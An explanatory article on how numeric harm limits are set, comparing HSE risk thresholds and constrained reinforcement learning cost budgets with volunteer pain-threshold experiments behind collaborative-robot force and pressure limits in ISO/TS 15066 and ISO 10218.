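# How numeric limits on harm are chosen: robot contact limits, constrained reinforcement learning and general-purpose AI

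## What a numeric harm budget is and which choices it contains

Engineers, AI researchers and safety regulators often set numeric limits on the harm a machine or activity may cause. Three examples from largely unrelated fields show the range.

A factory robot that works beside people without a fence may press on a trapped hand or finger with at most 140 newtons, roughly the weight of a 14-kilogram load. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives this limit. A simulated robot in Safety Gym, a set of test environments from the AI company OpenAI, may act unsafely in an average of 25 out of every 1,000 time steps. Ray, Achiam and Amodei set that limit for their experiments in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work in Great Britain, has a limit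 for members of the public on whom an industrial activity imposes a risk. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) puts the border of the unacceptable at a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of dying from that risk.

Each of these is a harm budget: a stated maximum amount of harm, or of risk of harm, that a system may cause.

### Reinforcement learning in plain words

Reinforcement learning trains software, called the agent, by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that is higher the better it is doing at its task. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the average total reward per episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish.

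In Safety Gym, the agent steers a robot across a cluttered floor, for instance to a marked goal, and earns reward for getting closer. The layout changes at random with every episode. A separate number, the cost, measures harm or rule-breaking. It is 1 for any step in which the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a danger zone or knocking a fragile object, and 0 otherwise. The researcher then sets a cost budget, d, which limits the expected total cost per episode. The agent has to find the policy with the highest reward among those that stay within d. Theorists call this set-up a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

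Ray and colleagues argue for keeping reward and cost as separate numbers because the "do"s and the "don't"s of a job are different kinds of instruction. An agent rewarded for assembling widgets may learn very little about assembling doodads, but a cost for striking a human should carry over from one job to the next.

### The choices behind the number

Whoever sets a harm budget has to decide what counts as harm, and the answer can change within a single document. DGUV lists two limits for each part of the body. The pressure limit is set at pain onset, the lowest load at which a person says that pressure has turned into slight pain. The force limit guards against slight injury, including injury to deeper tissue that a soft, padded surface could cause without much pressure on the skin. In Safety Gym, hitting a vase counts as 0 in one task and as 1 in the harder version of that task. HSE has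 proposed numerical limits for only a few categories of risk, chiefly risks of death, and even there it found no agreed way to weigh the death of a child against that of an elderly person.

A harm budget doesn't limit harms that nobody has listed. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning argue that if the designer writes a faulty cost function, the agent can be unsafe however strict the limit, so the budget only moves the problem elsewhere. Ray and colleagues reply that an agent can learn costs from human feedback, much as it can learn rewards. The designer then has less to specify by hand, but a learned cost function can also miss harms.

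The choice of unit determines which harms count as equal. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a cost can be a yes-or-no signal or a distance from the edge of the safe region. With a yes-or-no signal, a robot that brushes against a vase scores the same for that step as one that crashes into a pillar. A robot that spends ten steps in a danger zone scores ten times as much as one that crosses it in a single step, whether or not its behavior is ten times as bad.

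A harm limit also has to specify whom it protects. HSE usually calculates risk for a hypothetical person in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as someone who is always at home in the house next to the plant. It also sets the limit for workers at 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times higher than for the public. For robots, the designer has to pick a percentile, the value below which a given share of measurements lies, because people differ in how much pressure they can take before it hurts. A force limit at the 10th percentile of pain onset would hurt about one person in ten, and one at the median would hurt about half. The designer also has to choose the population to which the percentile applies. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* gives a method for fitting a limit to a chosen percentile of a workforce with a chosen mix of men and women.

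The three opening numbers apply over different periods: one contact, one episode and one year. Other industries set limits per unit of use. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At exactly that rate, airlines that together fly 50 million hours a year would expect one such failure in twenty years. If they flew ten times as much, they would expect one every two years under the same limit. A yearly limit per person also doesn't cap total harm. HSE accepts that small risks to individuals can add up to a total that society will not tolerate, and it keeps a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once.

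A harm budget also involves a choice between limiting the average and limiting the worst case. Ray and colleagues limit the expected cost, which is an average over many episodes. An agent meets their limit if it spends 25 steps of every episode in a danger zone, but also if it stays out of the danger zone for 39 episodes and spends all 1,000 steps of the fortieth in it. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that this treats rare severe events the same as frequent mild ones, which can lead to riskier behaviour.

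A designer can set a stricter limit by capping the probability that the total cost passes some threshold, or by capping the average cost over the worst few per cent of outcomes. One of the formulations in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires the total cost to stay within the limit with probability 1. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes all such limits on total cost from limits that must hold at every step.

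These forms cannot always be converted into one another. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works through one case, illustrated here with round numbers. If the expected number of unsafe steps in a run is at most 0.01, the chance of any unsafe step is at most 1 in 100. The reverse does not hold, because a robot with a 1-in-100 chance of entering an unsafe state might stay there for fifty steps each time, and its expected number of unsafe steps would then be 0.5.

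A safety margin is the gap between the limit and the level at which the evidence indicates harm. HSE describes a standard procedure for chemicals in workplace air, which starts from the highest exposure with no observed ill effect and applies uncertainty factors to arrive at the limit. A margin can also come from rounding down. The DGUV table allows a brief blow to reach twice the force of a steady squeeze, while the literature gave multipliers of at least two and usually more.

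Limits also differ in whether harm below them must still be reduced, so the word "budget" fits some better than others. Ray and colleagues treat the threshold as a saturation point, below which reducing the measured harm further no longer makes the system usefully safer. An agent therefore loses nothing by using its whole allowance. Under British law, by contrast, an employer whose risks fall under HSE's upper limit must still reduce them until further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the risk they remove.

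Who makes these choices varies widely. Ray and colleagues call d "human-selected", and in the Safety Gym software the system's designer sets it. Accident insurers and an international standards committee were involved in setting the robot limits. According to the gripper manufacturer Robotiq, the 140-newton figure is now in an informative annex of the 2025 robot safety standard, so it is not mandatory, but industry uses it as a benchmark.

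HSE's limits have a more public history. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the regulator publish guidelines on tolerable risk because, in words HSE quotes, "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". The limits that followed came out of long negotiation, and HSE calls them guidelines to apply with common sense. HSE still relies on the framework. Under the UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance*, decision-makers should also involve the public alongside the technical analysis. For advanced AI, Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to set the level, ahead of the companies that build the systems.

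### How much harm, and how much is too much

Any harm budget involves a factual question about how much harm a given exposure causes and a value judgment about how much of that harm is acceptable. Measurement can answer the factual question, at least in principle, but it cannot settle the value judgment.

An experiment could establish how many people in a hundred feel pain when a hand is trapped with a force of 140 newtons. It could not establish whether the limit should be set at the onset of pain or of bruising, or whether hurting five people in a hundred is acceptable and hurting twenty is not. Koessler and colleagues explain that standard risk management separates these tasks: analysts first estimate the level of risk, then compare it with a threshold set beforehand. Setting the threshold means deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the expense of precautions should count,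 and what to do when all of these are uncertain.

HSE distinguishes a hazard, which is something with the potential to cause harm, from a risk, which is the chance that the harm will occur. It also calls some risks "tolerable" without calling them acceptable. A tolerable risk is one that society as a whole will live with for certain benefits, provided that someone keeps it under control, though individuals may still object to bearing it.

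In practice the two questions overlap, and HSE itself found it often very difficult to separate assessing a risk from managing it. For example, the choice of hypothetical person looks technical, but it can build a judgement about whose safety matters into the estimate before anybody has discussed a limit. A calculation for a healthy adult who is out at work all day will give a lower risk than one for a frail neighbour who never leaves the house.

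### Hard limits, average budgets and weighted penalties

Once the harm, the unit and the people are settled, there are still several ways to build a limit into a decision. A courier firm that wants its drivers to speed less could set a hard limit, which forbids any speeding at all. It could instead set a budget on an average, such as five minutes of speeding per driver per week, averaged over the year. A driver could then speed for twenty minutes in one week if they don't speed in the next three. Or the firm could use a weighted penalty, such as docking £2 from a driver's pay for every minute of speeding. The £2 is the penalty weight, usually written λ, which converts a unit of harm into lost reward.

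A customer offers a driver £50 to deliver an urgent parcel that will arrive on time only if she speeds for twenty minutes. Under the hard limit, she refuses. Under the average budget, she accepts if she has enough minutes left. Under the penalty, she accepts because she still keeps £10 after losing £40, and she will do the same tomorrow if the customer makes the same offer. The penalty fixes the price of each minute of speeding but doesn't limit the amount, while the budget limits the amount and leaves the value of a minute to depend on the offers that come in.

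Ray and colleagues raise the same difficulty about penalties in reinforcement learning. A designer who knows how much cost is acceptable cannot work out the matching penalty weight before training the agent. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the weight is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. A fixed weight also does not guarantee safety during training, while the agent is still finding out what is dangerous.

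Penalties are attractive when nobody can list the harms in advance. Some researchers use an impact penalty, which deducts reward for changing the world, even in ways the designer didn't foresee. Hard limits also have a drawback, because when chance plays a part, the only policy that can guarantee zero harm may be one that does nothing.

The opening numbers are limits of different types. The 140-newton figure is a hard limit on each contact, and a robot system that exceeds it in a test fails. The budget of 25 unsafe steps applies to an average. HSE's 1 in 10,000 caps a probability, so some of the people exposed may die of the hazard even if their risk stays within the cap all their lives.

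### What different kinds of evidence can contribute

Experiments on volunteers measure harm most directly, because the volunteers are like the people the limit should protect. For ethical reasons, researchers can cause only mild harm, such as pressing on a forearm until it hurts slightly.

Once someone has chosen a harm budget, a designer can use mathematical theory to work out whether any policy satisfies the limit and how much the limit reduces the reward, but no theorem determines what the budget should be. Simulation provides millions of steps of experience without putting anyone at risk, but the programmer defines what counts as harm in it.

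Accident records give counts of real deaths, but they are informative only where enough accidents have happened. Surveys show which risks people say they would accept, though the answers depend on how well people can picture the risk. Where the harm is new or very rare, regulators and companies fall back on expert estimates and on law.

A risk threshold for general-purpose AI is a limit on the probability of harm of a given severity. A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model that triggers safeguards. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled, but in 2024 they judged estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. They advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds and to use risk thresholds to help set them.

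## Volunteer experiments on pain from robot contact

To find out how hard a robot can press on people before it hurts, researchers press on volunteers and ask them. Hardly anyone had done this systematically before robots began to work beside people without a fence. When physicians at the University of Mainz searched the literature in 2010, they found no standardised measurements of pressure pain across the body. Three groups have since tested a total of nearly 400 volunteers: the Mainz physicians, Kyung Hee University in South Korea, and the Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation in Magdeburg, which worked with doctors from the local university. All three looked for pain onset, the point at which pressure starts to hurt, but they did not all explain it to their volunteers in the same way.

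### A clamping test from start to finish

Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014) report the Mainz experiment in *Kollaborierende Roboter*. They tested 100 healthy people, 57 men and 43 women aged 18 to 66, at 29 points from the forehead to the calf. They agreed on the points with robotics experts from a German standards committee. They left out the eyes and the larynx because pressing there is dangerous, women's breasts because they are especially sensitive, and the feet because workers wear safety shoes.

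The experiments used an algometer, a machine that pushes a probe against the body and records the force. The probe was a square plunger with rounded edges and a face of about 1.9 square centimetres, roughly the size of a thumbnail. Volunteers first had a medical examination and ten practice runs, so that they would know the procedure and not be afraid of it.

For a test on the forearm, the examiner rests the arm on a support so that the plunger meets the skin at a right angle. The machine then raises the force by 5 newtons per second (2 at the temple, jaw muscle and neck, which are more sensitive or easier to injure). The volunteer presses a handheld button when the pressure becomes just noticeably painful. The plunger pulls back at once, and the force at the moment of the press counts as the volunteer's pain threshold. A half-second delay in reacting adds 2.5 newtons to the forearm result.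 Afterwards the volunteer rates the pain from 0 to 20 and the examiner checks the skin. The team tested each point in three separate rounds, which meant 87 tests for a man and 84 for a woman, because it left out the chest muscle for women. Most volunteers needed two days.

Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe the Fraunhofer version, in which a supervisor turned a crank to drive the probe forward. The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds on headphones, because people tend to tense their muscles when they know a load is coming. The team used a copy of the Mainz plunger as the probe for a robot's semi-sharp edges and a soft foam disc, 30 millimetres across, as the probe for its blunt surfaces.

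The choice of two probes rests on a simple model of how pain depends on contact area. When the contact is small and hard, pressure causes the pain, so the force a person can take grows in proportion to the area: F = pA, where A is the area and p is the pressure at which pain starts. Above a certain area, that force stays constant. Tests with the semi-sharp probe measure p, and tests with the blunt probe measure the constant force.

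Behrens and Pliske attribute this shape to how the spinal cord handles pain signals from the skin. It adds the signals up and passes them on only when the sum crosses a threshold. A few strong signals from under an edge can cross the threshold, and so can many weak ones from under a wide surface.

### An impact test, and why it only brackets the threshold

A blow is over too quickly for a volunteer to press a button in time. In impact tests at Kyung Hee University, the force peaked on average 28 to 41 milliseconds after contact. Researchers therefore have to deliver separate blows, each slightly harder than the last, and find out after each one whether it hurt.

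To test a blow to the forearm, the Fraunhofer supervisor straps the arm into a rigid socket and aims a pendulum, a weight hanging from parallel bars 80 centimetres long, at the marked spot. The supervisor releases it from a low notch, and a sensor behind the probe records the peak force. If the blow doesn't hurt, the supervisor catches the pendulum on the rebound and hooks it one step higher, and it strikes again about five seconds later. Each step adds 0.05 metres per second to the speed, or 0.01 in tests on the head. The series ends when the volunteer says "stop" or the pendulum reaches its top speed of 1.25 metres per second, about walking pace.

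To choose the steps, the team modelled human tissue as a simple spring. A pendulum of mass m and speed v has kinetic energy ½mv². If a spring of stiffness c absorbs all of it, the peak force is v√(mc). Peak force is therefore proportional to speed, so equal steps in speed give equal steps in force. This is only approximate, because real tissue stiffens as it compresses and also damps the impact.

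The team tested the heavier pendulum, of about 16 kilograms, first and one of about 6 kilograms at least three days later, because this order saved time. By the formula, the lighter pendulum hits with roughly 40 per cent less force at the same speed, so the supervisor could safely start the later session near the speed that had caused pain in the earlier one.

If a blow of 120 newtons doesn't hurt a volunteer and the next one, of 130 newtons, does, the volunteer's pain threshold lies somewhere in between. Statisticians call such results interval-censored, and the Fraunhofer team handled them by using the midpoint, here 125 newtons. Clamping tests don't have this gap, because the probe passes through every force on the way up.

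Two cases have no midpoint. If the first blow hurts, the team records half its force. If even the fastest blow doesn't hurt, the team records the force of that blow, which is below the volunteer's threshold. The method therefore understates the thresholds of the least sensitive people.

The Korean team also used a pendulum. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024) reports tests on the upper arm and thigh of 37 people aged 19 to 32, all of them men because few women applied. The pendulum weighed about 13 kilograms and carried an aluminium wedge or cylinder, shapes that resemble the surfaces of common industrial robots. The team raised its speed from 0.8 metres per second in steps of 0.1 to at most 2, a cap taken from earlier injury tests on minipig skin. They did not fasten the arm or leg. They also tried to record pressure, but the sensor film covered the contact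 area badly and was probably too slow for the brief peaks, so the study gives only forces.

### The forces at which contact starts to hurt

The Fraunhofer tests, which ran from 2015 to 2019, are the broadest of these experiments. They involved 112 people in five groups and produced about 29,000 readings at 28 locations. The table gives Behrens and Pliske's results for the blunt probe.

| Body location | Clamping: median, with lowest and highest reading (N) | Impact: median (N) |
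|---|---|---|
| Jaw muscle | 22 (4–86) | 48 |
| Abdominal muscle | 36 (5–157) | 51 |
| Forehead | 76 (3–294) | 85 |
| Forearm muscle | 76 (20–325) | 130 |
| Palm, weaker hand | 100 (6–525) | 236 |
| Forefinger pad, weaker hand | 100 (10–428) | 291 |
| Thigh muscle | 106 (33–306) | 155 |
| Back of the hand, weaker hand | 107 (21–263) | 188 |
| Middle of the shin | 111 (51–359) | 202 |

A typical jaw muscle starts to hurt at about a fifth of the force that a palm can take. The spread between people at the same spot is even larger. On the palm, one clamping test ended at 6 newtons and another at 525. For most locations, the table's roughly 200 clamping readings come from about 40 people, each pressed five times, so the number of readings can make the results look more precise than they are.

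At every location, impacts had to reach a higher force than clamping before they hurt. The gap was smallest at the forehead and breastbone, where the median force was less than a fifth higher for impacts, and largest at the fingertips, where it was nearly three times as high. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, the later journal account of the same experiments, compares the two at the 75th percentile. Depending on the location, impacts took 1.1 to 2.7 times the force of clamping to hurt with the blunt probe, and 1.4 to 5.6 times the pressure with the semi-sharp probe.

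Different volunteers took the blows and the blunt clamping tests on the trunk, arms, hands and legs, so some of the difference in results could come from differences between the groups. On the head, the same 20 volunteers did both tests, and the difference was in the same direction, with a median of 59 newtons for a blow to the temple and 36 for clamping. Differences between the groups are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

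The size of the effect is less certain. The upper arm could take more force than the thigh in the Korean impact tests, but far less in the Fraunhofer tests. The Korean volunteers sat for the arm tests and stood for the thigh tests, with nothing holding the limb, and were hit with metal shapes instead of foam. Any of these differences might matter, and no one has yet varied them one at a time.

### Men, women and metalworkers

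Muttray and colleagues found higher pain thresholds in men than in women, and higher thresholds in the 40 metalworkers than in the other volunteers. Thirty of the metalworkers were men, but the statistical model included both sex and occupation, so the difference between occupations isn't simply due to sex.

The Fraunhofer team also expected manual work to have an effect and at first wanted at least 30 per cent of its volunteers to be blue-collar workers. It dropped this rule when the data showed no significant difference between them and the other volunteers. It is therefore an open question whether years of manual work make people less sensitive to pressure.

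The sex difference is better supported, though the Fraunhofer team did not find it everywhere. The team tested about 110 combinations of location, probe and type of contact separately and found a significant effect in 45. The lack of a significant effect in the others is only weak evidence that men and women are alike at those spots. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* itself cites an estimate that a study needs at least 41 men and 41 women to have a 70 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and none of the groups in the Fraunhofer tests was that large. Of the experiments in this section, only the one in Mainz had enough men and women, and the Korean ones had no women.

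The effect of age is less clear. It made little difference in Mainz, but Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 Korean men aged 20 to 50 at 15 points on the body and found that those under 30 felt pain at lower pressures, by up to a third at some points. Other research has generally found that older people feel pain at lower pressures. The older group in the Korean study had an average age of 38, so the study could hardly have shown how old age affects pain.

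### Why the laboratories agree on force but not on pressure

To check the Mainz results, the last of the five Fraunhofer groups, with eleven people, took clamping tests with a copy of the Mainz plunger. The two projects found similar forces. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, a summary of the Mainz project, gives median pain thresholds of 15 newtons for the jaw muscle and 58 for the forefinger pad. The Fraunhofer group's were 14 and 47.

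The two laboratories' pressure results differed widely. The Mainz medians for the same two spots were 66 and 185 newtons per square centimetre, and the Fraunhofer medians were 26 and 53.

Two Korean datasets help show which laboratory is the outlier. Park and colleagues also used a plunger of the Mainz size. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han, Park and colleagues (2022) tested 40 men in their twenties at all 29 points with a probe of their own design. The table gives the 75th percentile of the clamping pressures.

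| Body location | Mainz (N/cm²) | Fraunhofer check group (N/cm²) | Park and colleagues (N/cm²) | Han and colleagues (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 110 | 124 | 61 |
| Abdominal muscle | 140 | 40 | 91 | 39 |
| Inside of the elbow | 180 | 70 | 78 | 59 |
| Ball of the thumb | 200 | 59 | 119 | 46 |
| Back of the hand, weaker hand | 190 | 175 | 234 | 148 |
| Thigh muscle | 250 | 78 | 94 | 71 |
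| Calf muscle | 210 | 79 | 99 | 52 |

The Mainz and Fraunhofer pressure figures roughly agree for the bony back of the hand, but the Mainz figures are more than three times as high for soft, fleshy parts such as the thigh and the ball of the thumb. This difference is more likely to come from how the laboratories calculated pressure than from the Mainz volunteers being less sensitive to pain, because the forces measured at Mainz were not higher too.

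Both of them glued a thin film of sensors to the plunger. Muttray and colleagues noticed that the pressure rises mostly towards the edges and corners, but for technical reasons the film could not cover the corners. They estimated the missing values by extending the trend from neighbouring sensors, and multiplied the readings on the rounded edge by up to 3.88 to correct for its slope. They then rescaled all the values so that the total matched the force on the algometer. They wanted to find the highest pressure under the plunger, which could easily be in a corner where they had no sensor.

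Behrens and Pliske concluded that the Mainz pressures do not reflect people's real pain thresholds, and cited the 2019 Korean results as evidence. The results in the table support this conclusion for the elbow, thigh and calf, but at the abdomen and the ball of the thumb, the figures from Park and colleagues are about halfway between those of the two German laboratories. The Fraunhofer team also had to estimate the pressures at the corners. It began a computer simulation to check its estimates but ran out of money for it, so its pressures are unconfirmed too, and they come from tests on eleven people, compared with a hundred at Mainz.

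The instructions to the volunteers also differed. The Mainz researchers asked them to stop at the first pain they could feel. Park and colleagues asked for 4 to 5 on a scale where 10 is unbearable, and described this as half the worst pain of shutting a toe in a door. Their volunteers should therefore have tolerated higher pressures than those in Mainz, but at most points they stopped at lower ones, which is one more reason to doubt the Mainz figures. Han and colleagues asked for milder pain than Park and colleagues and recorded lower pressures at every point in the table, though they had also changed the probe.

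A newer experiment raises a problem with the usual plunger. In *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026) pressed square aluminium probes 7, 14 and 24 millimetres across against the arms and hands of eleven men. The middle probe, which was the usual plunger, needed the most force to cause pain at all six locations. Just above the elbow, pain began on average at 20 newtons with the small probe, 64 with the middle one and 32 with the large one. If the force a person can take rose with contact area and then levelled off, the large probe would have needed at least as much force as the middle one.

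The team then numbed the skin with an anaesthetic cream. Volunteers could now tolerate significantly more force from the small and large probes, as expected if much of the pain had come from the skin, but the cream made no significant difference with the middle probe. Lucas and colleagues cannot yet explain this and call for further study. The sample was only eleven men, and the supervisor knew which arms had been numbed. But if the result holds, the middle probe, which was used to measure most of the clamping pressures in the table, is unusual, and thresholds measured with it may be too high for robot parts of other sizes.

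### Pressing on to the limit of what people can bear

In Han and colleagues' experiment, volunteers signalled when pain began, and the supervisor kept turning the wheel until they could bear no more. With the soft probe, the 75th percentile for the pad of the weaker forefinger was 157 newtons at onset and 529 at the limit. For the abdomen, it was 37 newtons at onset and 149 at the limit. Across the 29 points, the limit was about two and a half to six times the force at onset.

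The team photographed the skin at least a day later and asked about any remaining pain after one to two days. Some volunteers had redness or small bruises, and most were still sore when pressed at the base of the neck and on the breastbone. A specialist judged that nobody needed treatment. The paper reports no skin reaction of grade 3 or above on its five-point scale, but the captions label some of its sample photographs grade 3, so the count of milder injuries may not be fully reliable.

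Han and colleagues suggest that safety rules could use the limit of bearable pain instead of the onset of pain, because robots could then work faster at little extra risk. Two of the researchers worked for the company Safetics. The data show that healthy young men can take force well above the onset of pain without serious harm. But these men had agreed to the pain and could stop it at any time, unlike a worker whose hand is caught.

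### What researchers may do to volunteers

Ethics committees approved all of these experiments and influenced what the researchers could learn. In Magdeburg, physicians assessed the risk to each part of the body beforehand and set the order of the tests. The team began with arms and legs, which withstand loads well, and tested the trunk and head only after confirming that pain starts at forces far below those that injure. An insurance company covered the volunteers and paid no claims.

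The same physicians refused to allow any test on the neck muscle. They feared that a volunteer might briefly lose consciousness and fall, because nerves that control vital functions run close to the muscle. Mainz and Kyung Hee did press slowly on the neck, though no group struck it with a pendulum, so the doctors involved did not all agree about the danger.

The Fraunhofer team estimated the missing value for the neck from the Mainz data. In 2019 it multiplied the value for the jaw muscle by 1.1, but in the journal article it multiplied the value for the temple by 1.2. Neither result is a measurement of how hard a blow a neck can take.

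The argument for setting limits at the onset of pain is that pain comes before injury. This was nearly always true in the Mainz study. In 12,047 tests, Muttray and colleagues recorded 211 skin changes, mostly redness that faded within minutes. But ten people developed a total of sixteen small bruises on the pelvis, thigh or calf, always from the second round onwards. The physicians took one woman out of the study because of bruising. For a few people, pressure that only just hurts can leave a bruise if repeated. The Fraunhofer team saw no injuries.

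### How far the results reach beyond the laboratory

A worker hit by a robot will usually be free to move, but in the Fraunhofer tests, straps and cushions held the body part in place so that the probe would strike the right spot. *An energy-centric perspective on safety for physical human-robot interaction under ISO guidelines* (2026) explains that if the body part can recoil, some of the robot's energy goes into moving it. If it can't, the tissue has to absorb more of the energy, which makes this the most cautious case to plan for. Speed limits based on tests with strapped limbs are therefore likely to be cautious. Force limits are less clearly so, because the sensor measures the force that reaches the body whether or not the limb moves.

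The thresholds also apply only to the points the researchers pressed. Sensitivity can change considerably within a few centimetres, and *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* warns against applying a result for one point to the whole region around it.

All the data depend on volunteers reporting their own pain. When Lucas and colleagues repeated a test three times on the same person, the results typically varied by about 14 per cent, far less than they differed between people, so the volunteers weren't merely guessing. But two people may still mean different things by slight pain, and mood or worry may shift the point at which someone presses the button.

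The details in Muttray and colleagues suggest that the 100 Mainz volunteers were not representative, although DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) says they were. Apart from the metalworkers, they were university students and staff and their acquaintances. Half of the volunteers were under 32. On a personality test, 77 of the 100 scored below average for neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distress, perhaps because people who worry less are more likely to sign up for this kind of experiment.

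The researchers also excluded anyone whom the tests might endanger or whose condition might distort the results. In Mainz they excluded people with chronic pain, clotting disorders or brittle bones, people who took painkillers or blood thinners, and pregnant women, though many people in these groups work. DGUV's summary of the project accordingly says that the results don't readily apply to sick people.

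The gap between the people tested and the people robots will touch is wider outside factories. Han and colleagues expect their criterion to be useful in many settings besides industry, but all their volunteers were healthy men in their twenties. The 2026 experiment by Lucas and colleagues also tested only men, at the funder's request, and the oldest was 58. None of these experiments included children or anyone as old as 70, although robots in shops, hospitals and care homes will come into contact with both.

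## How pain measurements became limits in robot safety standards

Engineers had force limits for robots that touch people before anyone had mapped pain thresholds across the body. The earliest table is in BGIA's *Design of workplaces with collaborative robots* (2009), a guide from the German accident insurers' research institute, now called IFA. The table limits clamping force, impact force and pressure for each of 15 body regions. For a hand or finger, the limits are 135 newtons for clamping, 180 newtons for impact and 60 newtons per square centimetre for pressure at any point.

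The institute based its numbers on a literature survey and on existing limits for closing edges, where a moving part such as a powered door can trap somebody. It called them orientation values and said later research might change them. They were meant to keep injuries slight, allowing bruises but not open wounds or broken bones.

### Measured pressures and estimated forces

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) followed in 2016 with a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. Its annex has limits for 29 spots on the body. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, by Behrens and colleagues, reports that only the limits for clamping pressure come from the Mainz volunteers. The limits for clamping force and for all impacts are estimates from the literature, and nobody had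 checked them on volunteers.

In *From Head to Toe*, Behrens and Elkmann (2019) describe a search of more than 800 sources that found only a few relevant studies of impacts, none of which clearly stated the level of harm it referred to. They conclude that the existing literature could not supply the limits. ISO added a note that it expected the values to change in future editions.

The 140-newton limit for a hand is one of the estimates. It appears in the same table as measured pain thresholds, but it is only 5 newtons above BGIA's figure, which allowed slight injuries. Behrens and colleagues read ISO/TS 15066 as stricter than BGIA, because contact must not go beyond the onset of pain and even slight injuries are unacceptable. Others read it differently. The Korean study *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* describes the limits as based on both pain and injury,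 and DGUV treats the force limits as protection against slight injury.

The impact limits have an even weaker basis. BGIA set them at 1 to 1.5 times its clamping limits, depending on the body region. ISO/TS 15066 uses multipliers instead, and DGUV's version of its table allows an impact to reach twice the clamping force. The Fraunhofer team later measured both kinds of contact with a blunt probe. The accompanying table compares BGIA's estimates with the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds in Behrens and Pliske.

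| Body location | Clamping: BGIA estimate (N) | Clamping: measured (N) | Impact: BGIA estimate (N) | Impact: measured (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 100 | 175 | 130 |
| Breastbone | 140 | 90 | 210 | 110 |
| Abdominal muscle | 110 | 60 | 160 | 80 |
| Forearm muscle | 160 | 100 | 220 | 170 |
| Back of the hand, weaker hand | 135 | 140 | 180 | 250 |
| Forefinger pad, weaker hand | 135 | 160 | 180 | 410 |
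| Thigh muscle | 220 | 160 | 250 | 220 |
| Middle of the shin | 140 | 150 | 170 | 270 |

The clamping estimates were close to the measured pain thresholds for the hand and shin, but nearly twice the threshold for the abdomen. BGIA was trying to prevent injury, so the gap doesn't mean it misjudged the abdomen. However, a robot that stays within such a limit can still cause a good deal of pain there.

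Doubling the clamping force to get an impact limit is also a poor approximation. At 17 of the 28 locations the Fraunhofer team tested, the 75th percentile for impacts was less than twice that for clamping. The multiplier is too high for the breastbone, where the measured ratio was 1.2, and too low for the fingertips, where it was about 2.6.

The Fraunhofer results also cast doubt on the clamping pressures in ISO/TS 15066, which should be its most reliable part because they came from tests on a hundred volunteers. At 18 of the 28 locations, blows started to hurt at a lower pressure than the Mainz limit for slow clamping. But within the Fraunhofer data, blows always took more pressure than clamping to cause pain. The Mainz pressures are therefore probably too high, as the comparison between laboratories already suggested. Behrens and Pliske recommended replacing them in future standards for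 this reason.

### What changed in the 2025 standard

In February 2025 ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots. The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 2, ISO 10218-2:2025, absorbed most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. The contact limits are now in Annex M, which is labelled "informative", meaning non-binding, in BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British edition. The 2016 limits were also non-binding, but the main text of the new edition includes a clause on verifying biomechanical limits.

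The standard gained legal weight in the European Union on 7 September 2026, when the EU's Official Journal listed it. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that if manufacturers follow a listed standard, their machines are presumed to meet the legal safety requirements it covers. That presumption comes from following the binding clauses, so it doesn't make the numbers in Annex M law.

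The 2025 edition probably did not adopt the Fraunhofer measurements. According to Robotiq, it still has the 140-newton limit for the hand, whereas the Fraunhofer team proposed separate clamping limits of 130 to 190 newtons for different parts of the hand and fingers. ISO's list of the main changes says that ISO/TS 15066 was moved into the standard but includes no new limit values. In June 2025, four months after the edition was published, work began on a separate document to succeed ISO/TS 15066. DIN's *Collaborative Safety*, a project page from the German standards institute, gives the document a title that includes the words "Biomechanical thresholds and data". DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* says that the standards committees have the new results and will take them into account in the next revision.

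### At the 75th percentile, most people feel pain

Behrens and Pliske report that ISO/TS 15066 and DGUV's guide are both meant to set limits at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds. Zimmermann's 2024 IFA presentation, *Occupational Safety in Collaborative Robot Applications*, gives the same percentile. The clamping pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066, such as 140 newtons per square centimetre for the abdomen and 250 for the thigh, are indeed the 75th percentiles from Mainz.

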